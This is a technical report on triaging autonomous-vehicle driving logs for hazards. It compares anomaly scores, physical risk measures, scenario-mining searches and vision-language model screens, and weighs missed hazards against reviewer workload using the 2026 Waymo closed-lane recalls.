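Familiar dangers are harder to detect, because the recording may contain no evidence of them. A careful driver slows beside parked cars because children sometimes run out, even when no child is visible. Ordinary manoeuvres can be risky too. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) computed risk frame by frame and found that it rose sharply midway through a turn, when the car's side faced oncoming traffic. Such turns are common, so a detector trained on normal driving is unlikely to flag them.

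Retraining can make this worse. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, a situation stops being a corner case once the training data include it. If a team retrains its detector every month on all the fleet's driving, the detector will gradually score recurring hazards as normal. Removing confirmed hazards from the training data helps only with hazards that reviewers have found.

### Scores that respond to the source of the footage

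Domain shift is a change in the conditions under which data are recorded, such as a different camera or city. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) explains that a model trained under the old conditions may assign low probability to everything recorded under the new ones. Normal and anomalous events then both get high anomaly scores.

Schmidt and colleagues measured how strongly such a change can affect scores. They trained an image network on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets, and scored new images by their distance from the training images. The score separated Cityscapes from A2D2, another German dataset, with an AUC of 99.9%, but it separated ordinary Cityscapes images from copies with artificial fog with an AUC of only 85.1%. The stronger response to a new dataset suited their goal of detecting unfamiliar conditions,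 but a team that used the score for triage would send reviewers many uneventful A2D2 streets.

Pavuluri and colleagues tested what this does to triage in August 2026. They used Meta's V-JEPA 2 as a frozen encoder, meaning that they never changed its weights. They then trained a small network, the predictor, on unlabelled clips from nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore. Their novelty score works as follows:

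1. The software cuts a clip into two-frame pieces and blanks out half of the image patches in each.
2. The encoder turns the full and blanked versions of each piece into two lists of 1,024 numbers.
3. The predictor estimates the full version's list, $z$, from the blanked version's list. Its estimate is $\hat{z}$.
4. The piece scores $1 - \cos(\hat{z}, z)$, which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. The clip's score is the average over its pieces.

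The first test had 64 clips, 32 worth reviewing and 32 routine. Of those worth reviewing, 13 came from Waymo's public dataset, 9 from BDD100K and 10 from nuScenes. All the routine clips came from nuScenes. The design seemed reasonable, since a real fleet also has to judge footage from new vehicles and cities. The novelty score reached an average precision of 0.89, against 0.50 for chance.

A score based only on which dataset each clip came from would have done equally well. If it ranked all 22 clips from Waymo and BDD100K first and the nuScenes clips after them in random order, its average precision would be about 0.90.

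Pavuluri and colleagues then tested how well the score separated the datasets. Its AUC was 96.5%, meaning that a random clip from Waymo or BDD100K nearly always scored higher than a random one from nuScenes. The average score was 0.103 for the outside clips and 0.027 for nuScenes. Training the predictor on nuScenes seems to have caused the gap, because a similar score that used no predictor had an AUC of 45%, close to chance.

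### The same score on clips from one dataset

The second test used 83 nuScenes clips, 20 of which were worth reviewing. The same trained predictor reached an average precision of 0.29, about what a random ordering of such a short list would score.

Pavuluri and colleagues also trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the encoder's output for 437 labelled nuScenes clips. None of these clips shared a scene with the 83 test clips. They also tested the classifier on the 437 clips, using only scenes it hadn't trained on.

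| Ranking method | Average precision, 83 clips | AUC, 83 clips | Worth reviewing in top ten, 83 clips | Average precision, 437 clips | AUC, 437 clips | Worth reviewing in top ten, 437 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.24 | 50% | 2.4 | 0.21 | 50% | 2.1 |
| Novelty score | 0.29 | 53% | 3 | 0.32 | 62% | 2 |
| Distance from similar clips | 0.30 | 63% | 2 | 0.33 | 64% | 2 |
| Classifier trained on labels | 0.50 | 66% | 6 | 0.41 | 66% | 7 |

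The encoder's output therefore contains information about which clips deserve review, but the novelty score doesn't use most of it. Training on about five times as much unlabelled video didn't help. The average precision was 0.28, compared with 0.30 for an untrained predictor with random weights. Pavuluri and colleagues suspect that the predictor reduces its average error most easily by learning what all nuScenes footage has in common, so it learns little about brief, rare events.

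They conclude that the novelty score falls to chance within one dataset. The results on the 437 clips suggest a slightly milder conclusion, because the two label-free scores had AUCs of 62% and 64%, not far below the classifier's 66%. But AUC measures ranking across the whole list, and reviewers see only the top. Seven of the classifier's top ten clips were worth reviewing, compared with two for each label-free score, the number expected by chance.

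The study has limits. The second test had only 20 positives, too few to measure average precision closely. Two annotators decided which clips were worth reviewing. The researchers tested one encoder with one way of blanking out patches and averaged its output over each clip, which can dilute the signal from a brief event. Other encoders might do better, but a team would need to test them on clips from a single source to know.

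### What a new camera could do to the queue

In the invented fleet, a detector with an AUC of 75% put about 14 of the month's 100 hazards in its top 2,000 events. Suppose a tenth of the cars get a new camera that raises scores by as much as the change of dataset raised them in Pavuluri and colleagues' study. Suppose also that the hazards are spread evenly across the fleet and that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width.

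| Ranking (illustrative fleet) | Reviews of new-camera events | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| One list, before the new camera | 0 | 14 |
| One list, after the new camera | about 1,970 | 6 |
| A separate list for each camera, top 2% of each | 200 | 14 |

With one list, reviewers use nearly the whole budget on a tenth of the events. They open only about 30 of the 90,000 events from the other cars, even though those events include 90 of the hazards.

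A team can check for this problem without labels, because the log already records each event's camera, city and software version. It can group events by each of these and calculate the AUC for how well the anomaly score separates one group from the rest. An AUC far from 50% means the score partly sorts events by group. When the team has labels, it should include both hazardous and harmless events from every group, as Pavuluri and colleagues recommend, so that recognising the source doesn't help a detector.

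### Ranking events within their own group

The simplest fix is to rank events separately within each camera, city or software version. In *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to combine 20 sets of vehicle tracks from Europe, China and the United States. They calculated a risk value for every frame and kept the top 10% from each source, because road layouts and traffic density differed. They then applied fixed limits, such as braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. These limits matter because the top 10% of frames from a quiet motorway may contain nothing dangerous.

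Another approach adjusts each score by how spread out the nearby reference events are. Researchers developed it to detect faulty machines by sound, where recording conditions also change. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains that the best threshold can differ substantially between conditions, so one threshold for all of them works badly. A follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (2026), gives the adjusted score as

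$$A(x) = \min_{y}\left[\log D(x,y) - \alpha \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D(y,y_k)\right)\right],$$

where $D$ is the distance between two events, $y$ is a reference event, $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are its nearest neighbours in the reference set, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. An event from a new city lies 4 units from its nearest reference event, and reference events in that city are typically 4 units apart. Its score is $\log 4 - \log 4 = 0$. An event from the old city lies 2 units from its nearest reference event, but its neighbours are 0.5 apart, so it scores $\log 2 - \log 0.5 = 1.39$. Raw distance ranks the new city's event first, but the adjusted score ranks the old city's event first.

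The formula doesn't require city labels, but it does require enough reference events from each city. If the new city has only five reference events and $K$ is 16, most of the neighbours are far away in the old city. The second term then becomes too large, and the new city's hazards get scores that are too low. The method would also need testing on driving data before a fleet relied on it.

Adjusting scores within groups can hide a fault that affects a whole group, such as a software version that makes every car pass stopped school buses. A team should rank events within each version to build the review queue, but also compare each new version with the previous one on the same roads. If scores rise across a whole version, the team should investigate that rise separately and have reviewers watch a few events from that version.

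### Surprise as a measure of unusual behaviour

Removing the effect of the camera does not solve the cases of the carriage at the kerb and the hidden child. Requiring an event to be both unexpected and physically close to a collision may filter out rare but harmless events.

Three Waymo researchers proposed this rule, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*. They used a model that predicts a range of future positions for each road user and assigns each one a probability. Their measure, residual information, compares the probability $P(x)$ of what actually happened with that of the most likely outcome:

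$$h(x) = \log\frac{\max_{x'} P(x')}{P(x)}.$$

If the model gives a car an 80% chance of continuing and a 5% chance of stopping, then stopping scores $\log(0.80/0.05) = 2.8$ and continuing scores 0. The usual measure of surprise, $-\log P(x)$, would give 0.2 even to the most likely outcome.

A second measure, called Antithesis, compares an older and a newer forecast of the same moment. It counts only outcomes that looked unlikely before and look more likely now. If a car on a motorway has its indicator on, both changing lanes and staying in lane are plausible, so neither is surprising. If the car brakes suddenly instead, the measure can respond before the car has moved far from its expected position.

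Dinparastdjadid and colleagues argue that flagging events by closeness alone produces false alarms, because road users often pass close to one another on purpose, as when a cyclist cuts behind a moving car. Requiring surprise as well would remove such cases. They note that the measure needs a filter for relevance, since a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road is surprising but harmless. Their evidence is a demonstration on two events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped during a right turn. They didn't measure how many false alarms or real hazards the rule removes.

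The rule would probably miss familiar dangers such as steady tailgating, where the vehicles are close but their behaviour is unsurprising. A team worried about missed hazards should therefore also review events that are extreme on only one of the two measures.

Waymo still uses the idea of surprise. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a model of how a careful and competent driver updates expectations and chooses to brake or swerve. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes and doesn't describe it as a triage tool. But ReD runs automatically on thousands of scenarios, so an operator could in principle use a similar model to find events in which a robotaxi reacted later than a careful driver would have.

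Surprise can also measure how much road users affect one another, rather than danger. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the predicted paths of other road users change when one road user's movements are altered. The best version of the measure had a correlation above 0.82 with a model trained on people's judgements of which scenes were more interactive. A busy junction where everyone drives well would score high, so this measure is better suited to finding complicated scenes than hazardous ones.

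### Combining perceived and physical risk

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, left rarity out and scored risk directly. They multiplied two quantities, one for how likely a driver would feel a collision to be and one for how bad it would be. The first is a driver risk field, which covers the road ahead of the car:

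$$\text{DRF}(s,t) = a(s)\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the distance ahead, $t$ is the sideways distance from the car's path and $\sigma$ is the width of the field. The height, $a(s)$, falls to zero at a distance that increases with speed. The field also widens with distance and in turns. The second quantity rises with the other vehicle's kinetic energy and with the difference in speed. "Perceived" risk here comes from a formula, not from drivers' ratings of the events.

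Computing this for every frame is slow, so they trained a network to predict the risk values from a short stretch of past movement. They trained it on INTERACTION, a set of tracks from merges, roundabouts and junctions in several countries, and tested it on FLUID, which covers busy junctions with traffic lights. The hazardous and harmless test samples both came from FLUID, so differences between the datasets could not help the network tell them apart.

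| Score | AUC | Average precision | Precision at 100 | Precision at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time | 50.1% | 0.601 | 67% | 58% |
| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 49.3% | 0.615 | 72% | 59% |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | 67.6% | 0.777 | 98% | 73% |
| PODAR, an earlier risk model | 72.6% | 0.785 | 89% | 77% |
| Fused risk network | 79.2% | 0.825 | 95% | 80% |

The fused score had the best overall ranking, but the simple time gap did slightly better in the top 100. The high precision is largely due to how common hazards were in the test data. Post-encroachment time ranked samples no better than chance, yet its average precision was 0.60, which suggests that more than half of the samples were hazardous. In the invented fleet, under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a score with an AUC of 79.2% would put about 18 of the 100 hazards in the top 2,000, four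 more than the 75% detector. Its precision would be 0.9%.

Xiong and colleagues also report higher risk values on FLUID than on INTERACTION, and take this as a sign that the model detects riskier traffic. FLUID contains more conflicts, but changing datasets can raise scores by itself, so the ranking within FLUID is stronger evidence.

### Does adding rarity to physical risk help?

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. Its rarity measure, GSSM, learns how much space vehicles normally leave in a given situation and scores a gap by how unusually small it is. Li, Zhong and colleagues combined GSSM with the emergency index, which measures how hard a driver would have to brake to avoid the other vehicle.

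To set the weights, they trained on pairs of moments in which one was clearly riskier, without asking anyone to rate danger. A moment just before a crash or near-crash is riskier than an earlier one, and a moment from a conflict is riskier than one from normal driving. They also altered recorded moments, for example by shrinking a gap, to create riskier versions. If $R$ is the risk score, the model takes the probability that moment $A$ is riskier than moment $B$ to be

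$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}},$$

and training adjusts $R$ until these probabilities fit the pairs.

The data were 180 conflicts and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car Study, and a set of crashes from SHRP 2. The figures below are the average share of safe sequences that set off no warning, taken over the thresholds that catch 90% to 100% of the conflicts.

| Score | 100-Car | SHRP 2 |
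|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional time-to-collision | 80.1% | 52.0% |
| Emergency index | 83.9% | 45.0% |
| GSSM (rarity) | 82.8% | 76.5% |
| Emergency index and GSSM combined | 96.1% | not reported |
| Network trained directly on the pairs | 97.1% | 85.9% |

On the 100-Car data, the combination reduced false warnings from about 17% of safe sequences to 4%, which is good evidence that rarity and physical risk capture different things. But the test was easier than a fleet's ordinary driving, because Li and colleagues excluded safe sequences with braking above 1.5 metres per second squared. Harmless hard braking is one of a fleet's most common false alarms.

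The SHRP 2 column shows that domain shift affects physical measures too. The emergency index did about as well as GSSM on one study and far worse on the other. Teams that combine rarity with physical risk therefore still need to check each camera, city and software version separately. Li and colleagues tested the combination only on the study that supplied its training pairs.

A rule that puts a scene's effect on the car's behaviour ahead of its rarity could underrate dangerous events. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving scenes, uses a prompt that scores scenes this way. A scene in which a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without slowing could score low on the first criterion because the car didn't react.

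A team without labels can rank events by anomaly score and separately by physical risk, comparing only events from the same camera and software version, and send reviewers the top of both rankings. Once reviewers have labelled a few hundred events, the team can train a simple classifier on both scores and the encoder's output. The gain from 437 labels in Pavuluri's test makes this worth trying early, although the right number of labels depends on the budget. The team should keep the classifier only if it beats both rankings on events from the same sources.

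## Screen events with vision-language models

Motion-based scores can miss a robotaxi that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus, because the danger comes from what the bus's stop arm means. With a vision-language model, an operator can describe the hazard in words instead of looking for a threshold that captures it. Operators can use these models to search logs for a described scene or to screen every clip before people see any.

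### Hazards that depend on meaning

A semantic anomaly is a scene in which familiar things appear in a combination or context that doesn't fit. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define it through the relations between objects:

$$A(\text{image}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(o_i, o_j) \notin C \text{ for some pair of objects } o_i, o_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

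where $R$ is the relation between two objects and $C$ is the set of relations that people expect on a road. Trucks and traffic lights are both common, but a truck carrying traffic lights is an anomaly, and a car might treat the lights as real signals.

This definition leaves out what the car did. A school bus with its arm out is an expected sight, but driving past it is wrong. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the scene and the car's action as a pair. For example, the car should drive past a stop sign printed on a billboard without braking, but stop for a fire hose lying across the lane. Triage needs this second definition because reviewers have to judge what the car did.

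In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) tested whether detectors can find hazards of this sort. They defined 15 classes of anomaly, such as a child running from a guardian, a police chase and a dog leaving its owner. For each class they also simulated a normal counterpart, such as a child walking calmly beside an adult. Their 108 clips, 65 anomalous and 43 normal, come from a driving simulator, except for six clips of real footage.

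The best of 11 detectors reached an AUC of 57%, little better than chance. A detector that predicts the next video frame scored 45%, because a child runs at much the same speed towards a parent as away from one. Two others scored about 37%. Reversing their rankings would have given 63%, better than any of the 11, so some systematic difference between the clips was affecting their scores. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to training that reinforced wrong labels. The source of the footage could also explain it, since 28 of the normal clips came from a separate collection.

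Two of the benchmark's classes are collisions, which motion can reveal, so it isn't purely a test of semantic understanding. Other classes, such as an unattended bag, may pose little danger.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, four questions about single frames from the test clips. When they asked whether the scene contained anything dangerous or unusual, the model answered yes for all 220 anomalous frames and all 80 normal ones, so using it as a screen would catch every anomaly but save reviewers no work. When they asked what the car should do, its answers indicated an anomaly on 64% of the anomalous frames and 81% of the normal ones. A larger model with video might do better, because a single frame can't show which way a child is running.

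### Search by description

Analysts often know what they are looking for but have no trigger for it. Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, describe a method that turns a sentence into a search:

1. An analyst writes a description, such as "a car turns left across our path".
2. A language model receives the description and a list of 28 small functions, each of which checks one thing, such as whether a road user is turning or has something in front of it. The model writes a short program that combines them.
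3. The program runs over the recorded tracks of nearby road users and returns the ones that match, with the times.
4. The analyst watches the matching clips.

The analyst can read the program, so a bad search is easier to diagnose than a bad anomaly score. When Davidson and colleagues had a model write programs from these functions, it made two common errors. It often reversed a relation, so a search for bicycles in front of a car returned cars in front of bicycles. It also left out conditions. For example, a program for finding bicycles riding against traffic searched for all bicycles heading the opposite way to the recording car, including those riding correctly on the other side of the road.

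Tracks also leave out much of the information needed to understand a scene. They can show that a bus has stopped, but usually not that its stop arm is out.

### The 2026 scenario-mining competition

The Argoverse 2 Scenario Mining Challenge tests such searches on a public driving dataset. It uses the 10,000 descriptions that Davidson and colleagues compiled and 1,000 logs of about 15 seconds each, roughly 4.2 hours of driving. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, describe an entry from the carmaker Xiaomi EV and Huazhong University of Science and Technology that adds four things to the basic method:

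- AutoMine repairs tracks that the perception software has broken or duplicated.
- It rewords the description without changing the meaning. The rewording must not swap "stopped" for "parked", for example, or "passing" for "overtaking".
- Its programs can call a vision-language model. The software draws a box round a candidate in the camera image and asks about things that tracks don't record, such as traffic lights or attached objects.
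- It runs each program on real logs, summarises what came back, and has the language model correct the program if the results look wrong.

AutoMine came third on the main measure, HOTA-Temporal, with 36.38 out of 100, and the winner scored 38.50. At each of 19 levels of strictness about position, the measure is

$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \text{AssA}_\alpha}.$$

DetA measures how accurately the system finds the right road users, and AssA measures how well it tracks each one from frame to frame. Both count only the period when the description holds. A search that returns the right clip but picks out the wrong car scores badly, although a reviewer who opened the clip would still see the hazard. A score in the thirties therefore understates how useful the search is for triage.

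Timestamp balanced accuracy is a closer match to triage, and AutoMine came first on it with 77.21%. This metric averages the share of matching moments that the search finds and the share of non-matching moments that it rejects, so a search that returns nothing scores 50%.

A search can still return many false alarms at a reasonable balanced accuracy. Suppose 10 of the invented fleet's 100,000 events match a description. A search that finds 77% of matches and rejects 77% of everything else returns about 8 matches and 23,000 false hits. One that finds 55% and rejects 99.4% has nearly the same balanced accuracy but returns 5 or 6 matches and about 600 false hits. Cao and colleagues don't report the share of matches found and the share of non-matches rejected separately. Matches are also far more common in the benchmark than in a fleet, because Davidson and colleagues paired 8,000 descriptions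 with logs that contained the scene and 2,000 with logs that didn't.

On the validation logs, the additions raised AutoMine's HOTA-Temporal from 22.1 to 35.0. The largest gain, 7.4 points, came from improving the motion functions and adding the visual ones. Cao and colleagues tested these two changes together, so the contribution of vision alone is unclear.

Other teams improved the programs by giving the language model good examples. In *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write programs for the training logs. They kept the programs with a balanced accuracy above 80% as examples for later searches.

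### Coarse-to-fine search

Running a program over every track in every log is slow. *SMc2f* narrows the search first with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers. It computes these lists for all video frames in advance and cuts each 15-second log into overlapping three-second windows. It then compares the text description with each window and keeps the five best matches.

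A language model then uses ten similar searches that worked before as a guide to write a program that searches only the tracks in those windows. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. Finally, a small network trained on matching descriptions and tracks removes candidates that fit the description poorly.

On the validation logs, HOTA-Temporal rose from 40.2 for the basic method to 48.3 with the image filter, 51.3 with the examples and 53.1 with the final check. These scores aren't comparable with AutoMine's. Cao and colleagues' run of the basic method scored 21.3 with the same language model and starting tracks, so the two teams must have differed in set-up or scoring.

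The image filter also discards eight of the 13 such windows in a 15-second log, and the later steps can't recover any events in them. CLIP compares still frames, so it should be better at finding a fire engine than a car that fails to slow down.

### What nobody thought to ask for

A search finds only the kinds of events someone thought to look for. It is easy to write a search for cars passing stopped school buses after a news story about such an incident, but an operator that doesn't yet know its software has this fault has no particular reason to run that search.

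Davidson and colleagues ran into a related limit. Their functions couldn't express many interesting interactions, so they watched every validation and test video themselves, about 300 short logs. That is practical for a research team but not for a fleet.

An operator can reduce the gap by keeping a list of searches taken from traffic law, past recalls and other companies' incidents, and running it on every month's driving. The operator can add a search for each hazard that reviewers confirm. The list will still miss faults no one has seen before, so it can't replace methods that score every event.

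### Pre-screening clips

In pre-screening, a vision-language model labels every clip, and people review those it labels dangerous. Software samples frames from each clip and sends them to the model with a written definition of the hazard. The model outputs a label, usually one word.

*PaSBench-Video* (2026), a benchmark of safety warnings, used vision-language models to screen its videos. Two models each checked three frames per clip against four criteria. Clips went to human review only if both models approved them on all four, which removed about 70% of the candidates and left 1,634. Requiring agreement suits a benchmark, where losing a good clip matters little. A fleet operator who wants to avoid missing hazards would do better to send a clip to reviewers if either model flags it.

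### Cosmos-Reason1 on images and video

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (March 2026) tested Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an NVIDIA model for reasoning about physical scenes. They want to run it in the car as a monitor once or twice a second, but its error rates matter for triage too. They didn't train it for either test.

The first test used 2,162 still images of damaged and undamaged roads. The second used five-second windows of video, sampled at one frame per second, from clips for the hazard perception test that learner drivers take in the UK. The paper reports 224 clips, but its counts of right and wrong answers add up to 246.

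Runwal and colleagues also varied the model's quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. BF16 uses 16 bits, INT8 uses 8 and NF4 uses 4.

| Test | Format | Recall | Precision | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-damage images | INT8 | 45.1% | 84.1% | 33% |
| Road-damage images | NF4 | 47.0% | 82.8% | 38% |
| Hazard-perception video | BF16 | 77.3% | 37.8% | 47% |
| Hazard-perception video | INT8 | 75.8% | 38.2% | 45% |
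| Hazard-perception video | NF4 | 10.6% | 28.0% | 10% |

The precision on images looks good only because 79% of the images showed damage. Flagging images at random would have given a precision of 79%.

On video, NF4 did no better than chance, flagging 10.6% of the hazards and 10% of the harmless windows. Its overall accuracy, 68.7%, was still the highest of the three versions because most windows were harmless and it rarely flagged anything. A team that checked only accuracy would have chosen the worst version, which was about 0.05 seconds faster per window.

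Compression may not be the only cause, because the video test also limited the model's output to about one word. On images, NF4 worked only with a long prompt that listed kinds of damage and asked for a structured answer. With a shorter prompt, its recall fell to 5.7%. A team should repeat its accuracy tests whenever it changes the model's format or prompt.

Runwal and colleagues conclude that the system meets their precision goal of 80% and misses their recall goal of 90% by 13 points. However, they use the precision measured on images and the recall measured on video, where precision was below 40%.

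### Training on driving events

Training a model on labelled driving clips helps far more than changing the prompt. In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with the same Cosmos model and about 10,000 dashcam videos of collisions and near-collisions. They cut the videos into clips of four to six seconds and tested the model on 198 of them, 66 each of collisions, near-collisions and normal driving.

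Before training, the model found none of the collisions and labelled nearly everything normal. Afterwards it labelled 54.5% of the collisions correctly, with a precision of 94.7%. The low recall matters less for triage, because a collision labelled as a near-collision still reaches a reviewer. The published figures imply that the model labelled 19 of the 132 event clips as normal and wrongly flagged 4 of the 66 normal clips. NVILA-8B, another model the team trained, missed only 5 event clips and wrongly flagged 2 normal ones.

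Accuracy rose with frame rate, from 41% at one frame per second to 66% at 15 and 76% at 30, because the decisive moment often lasts under half a second and can fall between sampled frames. Runwal and colleagues sampled only one frame per second, which may have weakened their video results.

These scores may be too high. Bhat and colleagues cut six or seven overlapping clips from each video, and they describe dividing the clips, rather than the videos, between training and testing. If clips from one video ended up in both sets, the model was tested partly on footage it had trained on. Adejumo and colleagues measured a similar effect in their own trained model, which scored 94% when versions of the same scenario appeared in both sets and about 73% when they held out whole groups of scenes.

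Brusnicki and colleagues also found a large gain from training, on still images. They first asked 33 models whether a traffic scene was anomalous, and recall ranged from 16% to 82%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's recall rose from 62% to 90% when it described the street, the signs, the road users and the weather before answering. Training raised the recall of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 48% to 91%. But Gemini drafted the labels for both the training and test images, and people then corrected them, so some of the trained model's success may come from reproducing Gemini's mistakes that people missed.

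### Comparing the scene with the car's action

The monitor that Adejumo and colleagues published in November 2026 is the closest match to the school-bus problem. It works in two steps:

1. A vision-language model receives a short stretch of video that ends 2.5 seconds before the clip does, so that it can't see the outcome. It outputs what a driver should do next: continue, slow, stop or wait.
2. The software describes the car's actual motion in words, for example that it slowed from 45 mph to a stop. The model then compares this with its answer from the first step, using a fixed rule, and labels a mismatch as an anomaly.

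In a test on 235 computer-generated clips, 110 of them anomalous, the method caught 77.3% of the anomalies, compared with 53.6% when the same model judged the whole video in one step. But it correctly passed fewer of the normal clips, 88.0% compared with 92.8%.

The monitor was much better at spotting needless braking than missed hazards. In a variant with hand-marked decision times, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard. Passing a school bus is an example of ignoring a real hazard. Also, because the rule treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, the monitor can't flag a car that should have slowed and didn't.

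The results may not carry over to real footage because every clip was generated. Adejumo and colleagues also chose part of their prompt by testing more than 30 wordings on the same 235 clips, which probably made the scores too high.

### What the error rates would do to the queue

The table applies these rates to the invented fleet, assuming reviewers open a random 2,000 of the events the model passes on. The tests differed in footage and difficulty, so the table isn't a ranking of the models.

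| Screen (illustrative fleet) | Hazards passed on | Harmless events passed on | Hazards in 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 2 |
| Cosmos, untrained, BF16 | 77 | 46,600 | 3 |
| Cosmos, trained on dashcam clips | 86 | 6,100 | 28 |
| NVILA-8B, trained on dashcam clips | 96 | 3,000 | 62 |
| One-step monitor | 54 | 7,200 | 15 |
| Two-step monitor | 77 | 12,000 | 13 |

The two-step monitor catches far more anomalies than the one-step version but shows reviewers slightly fewer hazards, because its extra false alarms use up the budget. The NVILA figure is very uncertain because two errors on 66 normal clips are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.5% to 10%, or 500 to 10,000 false alarms in this fleet. Before relying on a screen, a team should run it on several thousand ordinary clips from its own cars.

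### Cost per clip

Published running times suggest that screening every event is feasible. These times come from different hardware, and the figure for human review uses the earlier assumption of three minutes per event.

| Method | Time per item | Time for 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one image | 0.08 seconds | 2 hours |
| Cosmos in BF16, one video window | 0.49 seconds | 13 hours |
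| Two-step monitor, one clip | 10 seconds | 280 hours |
| *SMc2f*, one description and one log | 21 to 24 seconds | 590 to 680 hours |
| Human reviewer | 3 minutes | 5,000 hours |

The *SMc2f* row is a high estimate of the time for a large search, because the model would need to write each program only once. But the time grows with each description added to a standing list.

Few studies compare the cost of human and model screening in dollars. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (Mohammed, Adams and colleagues, 2026) puts human viewing at 40 cents a video, assuming $8 an hour and three minutes a video. Screening 1,047 videos cost $2.52 with GPT-5.2 and $3.70 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, less than half a cent a video. However, the models read only titles and descriptions, and the videos showed social scenes rather than driving. Recall was also poor, with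 GPT-5.2 keeping 53% of the relevant videos and Claude 60%, while a free list of banned words kept 71%.

In the invented fleet, the two-step monitor would need about 280 processor-hours a month. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost $840, about the same as 2,000 human reviews at $8 an hour. Trained reviewers cost more than $8 an hour, so screening would probably cost less than human review.

### Explanations from the model

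Vision-language models can also explain their labels, but reviewers shouldn't rely on the explanations. *CrashSight* (2026) had a model draft descriptions of 250 roadside-camera clips, most of them crashes, and about 90% of the drafts needed substantial correction. The drafts often gave the wrong lane or direction of approach. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o correctly flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, but gave the truck's misalignment as the reason. A reviewer who reads a wrong explanation first may look for the wrong problem, so the review software should show explanations only after the reviewer has given a verdict.

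## Weigh missed hazards against false alarms

In the invented fleet, the two-step monitor flagged about 24 more hazards than the one-step version, but it also raised roughly 4,800 more false alarms. Reviewers would have to check about 200 extra events to find each extra hazard. To decide whether that is worthwhile, a team has to weigh the harm a missed hazard could cause against the work of those reviews.

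### What each error costs

The most obvious cost of a false alarm is the reviewer's time. If a review takes three minutes, and pay, software and supervision cost 100 dollars an hour, each review costs 5 dollars. The invented fleet then spends 10,000 dollars a month on its 2,000 reviews.

A false alarm also delays review of the events behind it in the queue. If reviewers work steadily through a month's events in shuffled order, a hazard waits two weeks on average to be seen. False alarms make hazards rarer in the queue too, and people miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare.

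A missed hazard can do far more harm than a false alarm. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so a fault that reviewers miss can recur on any of them until someone else finds it. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA.

The same kind of event can recur quickly. For the construction-zone recall of June 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, updated the software and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

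The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else it offered it, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

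Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents, so a company can lose permission to operate over a recurring fault before anyone is hurt. The case isn't evidence of failed triage, because Waymo's safety committee was already reviewing the April events on 20 April.

A rough estimate of the injury cost of a miss, $M$, is

$$M = n \times T \times q \times H,$$

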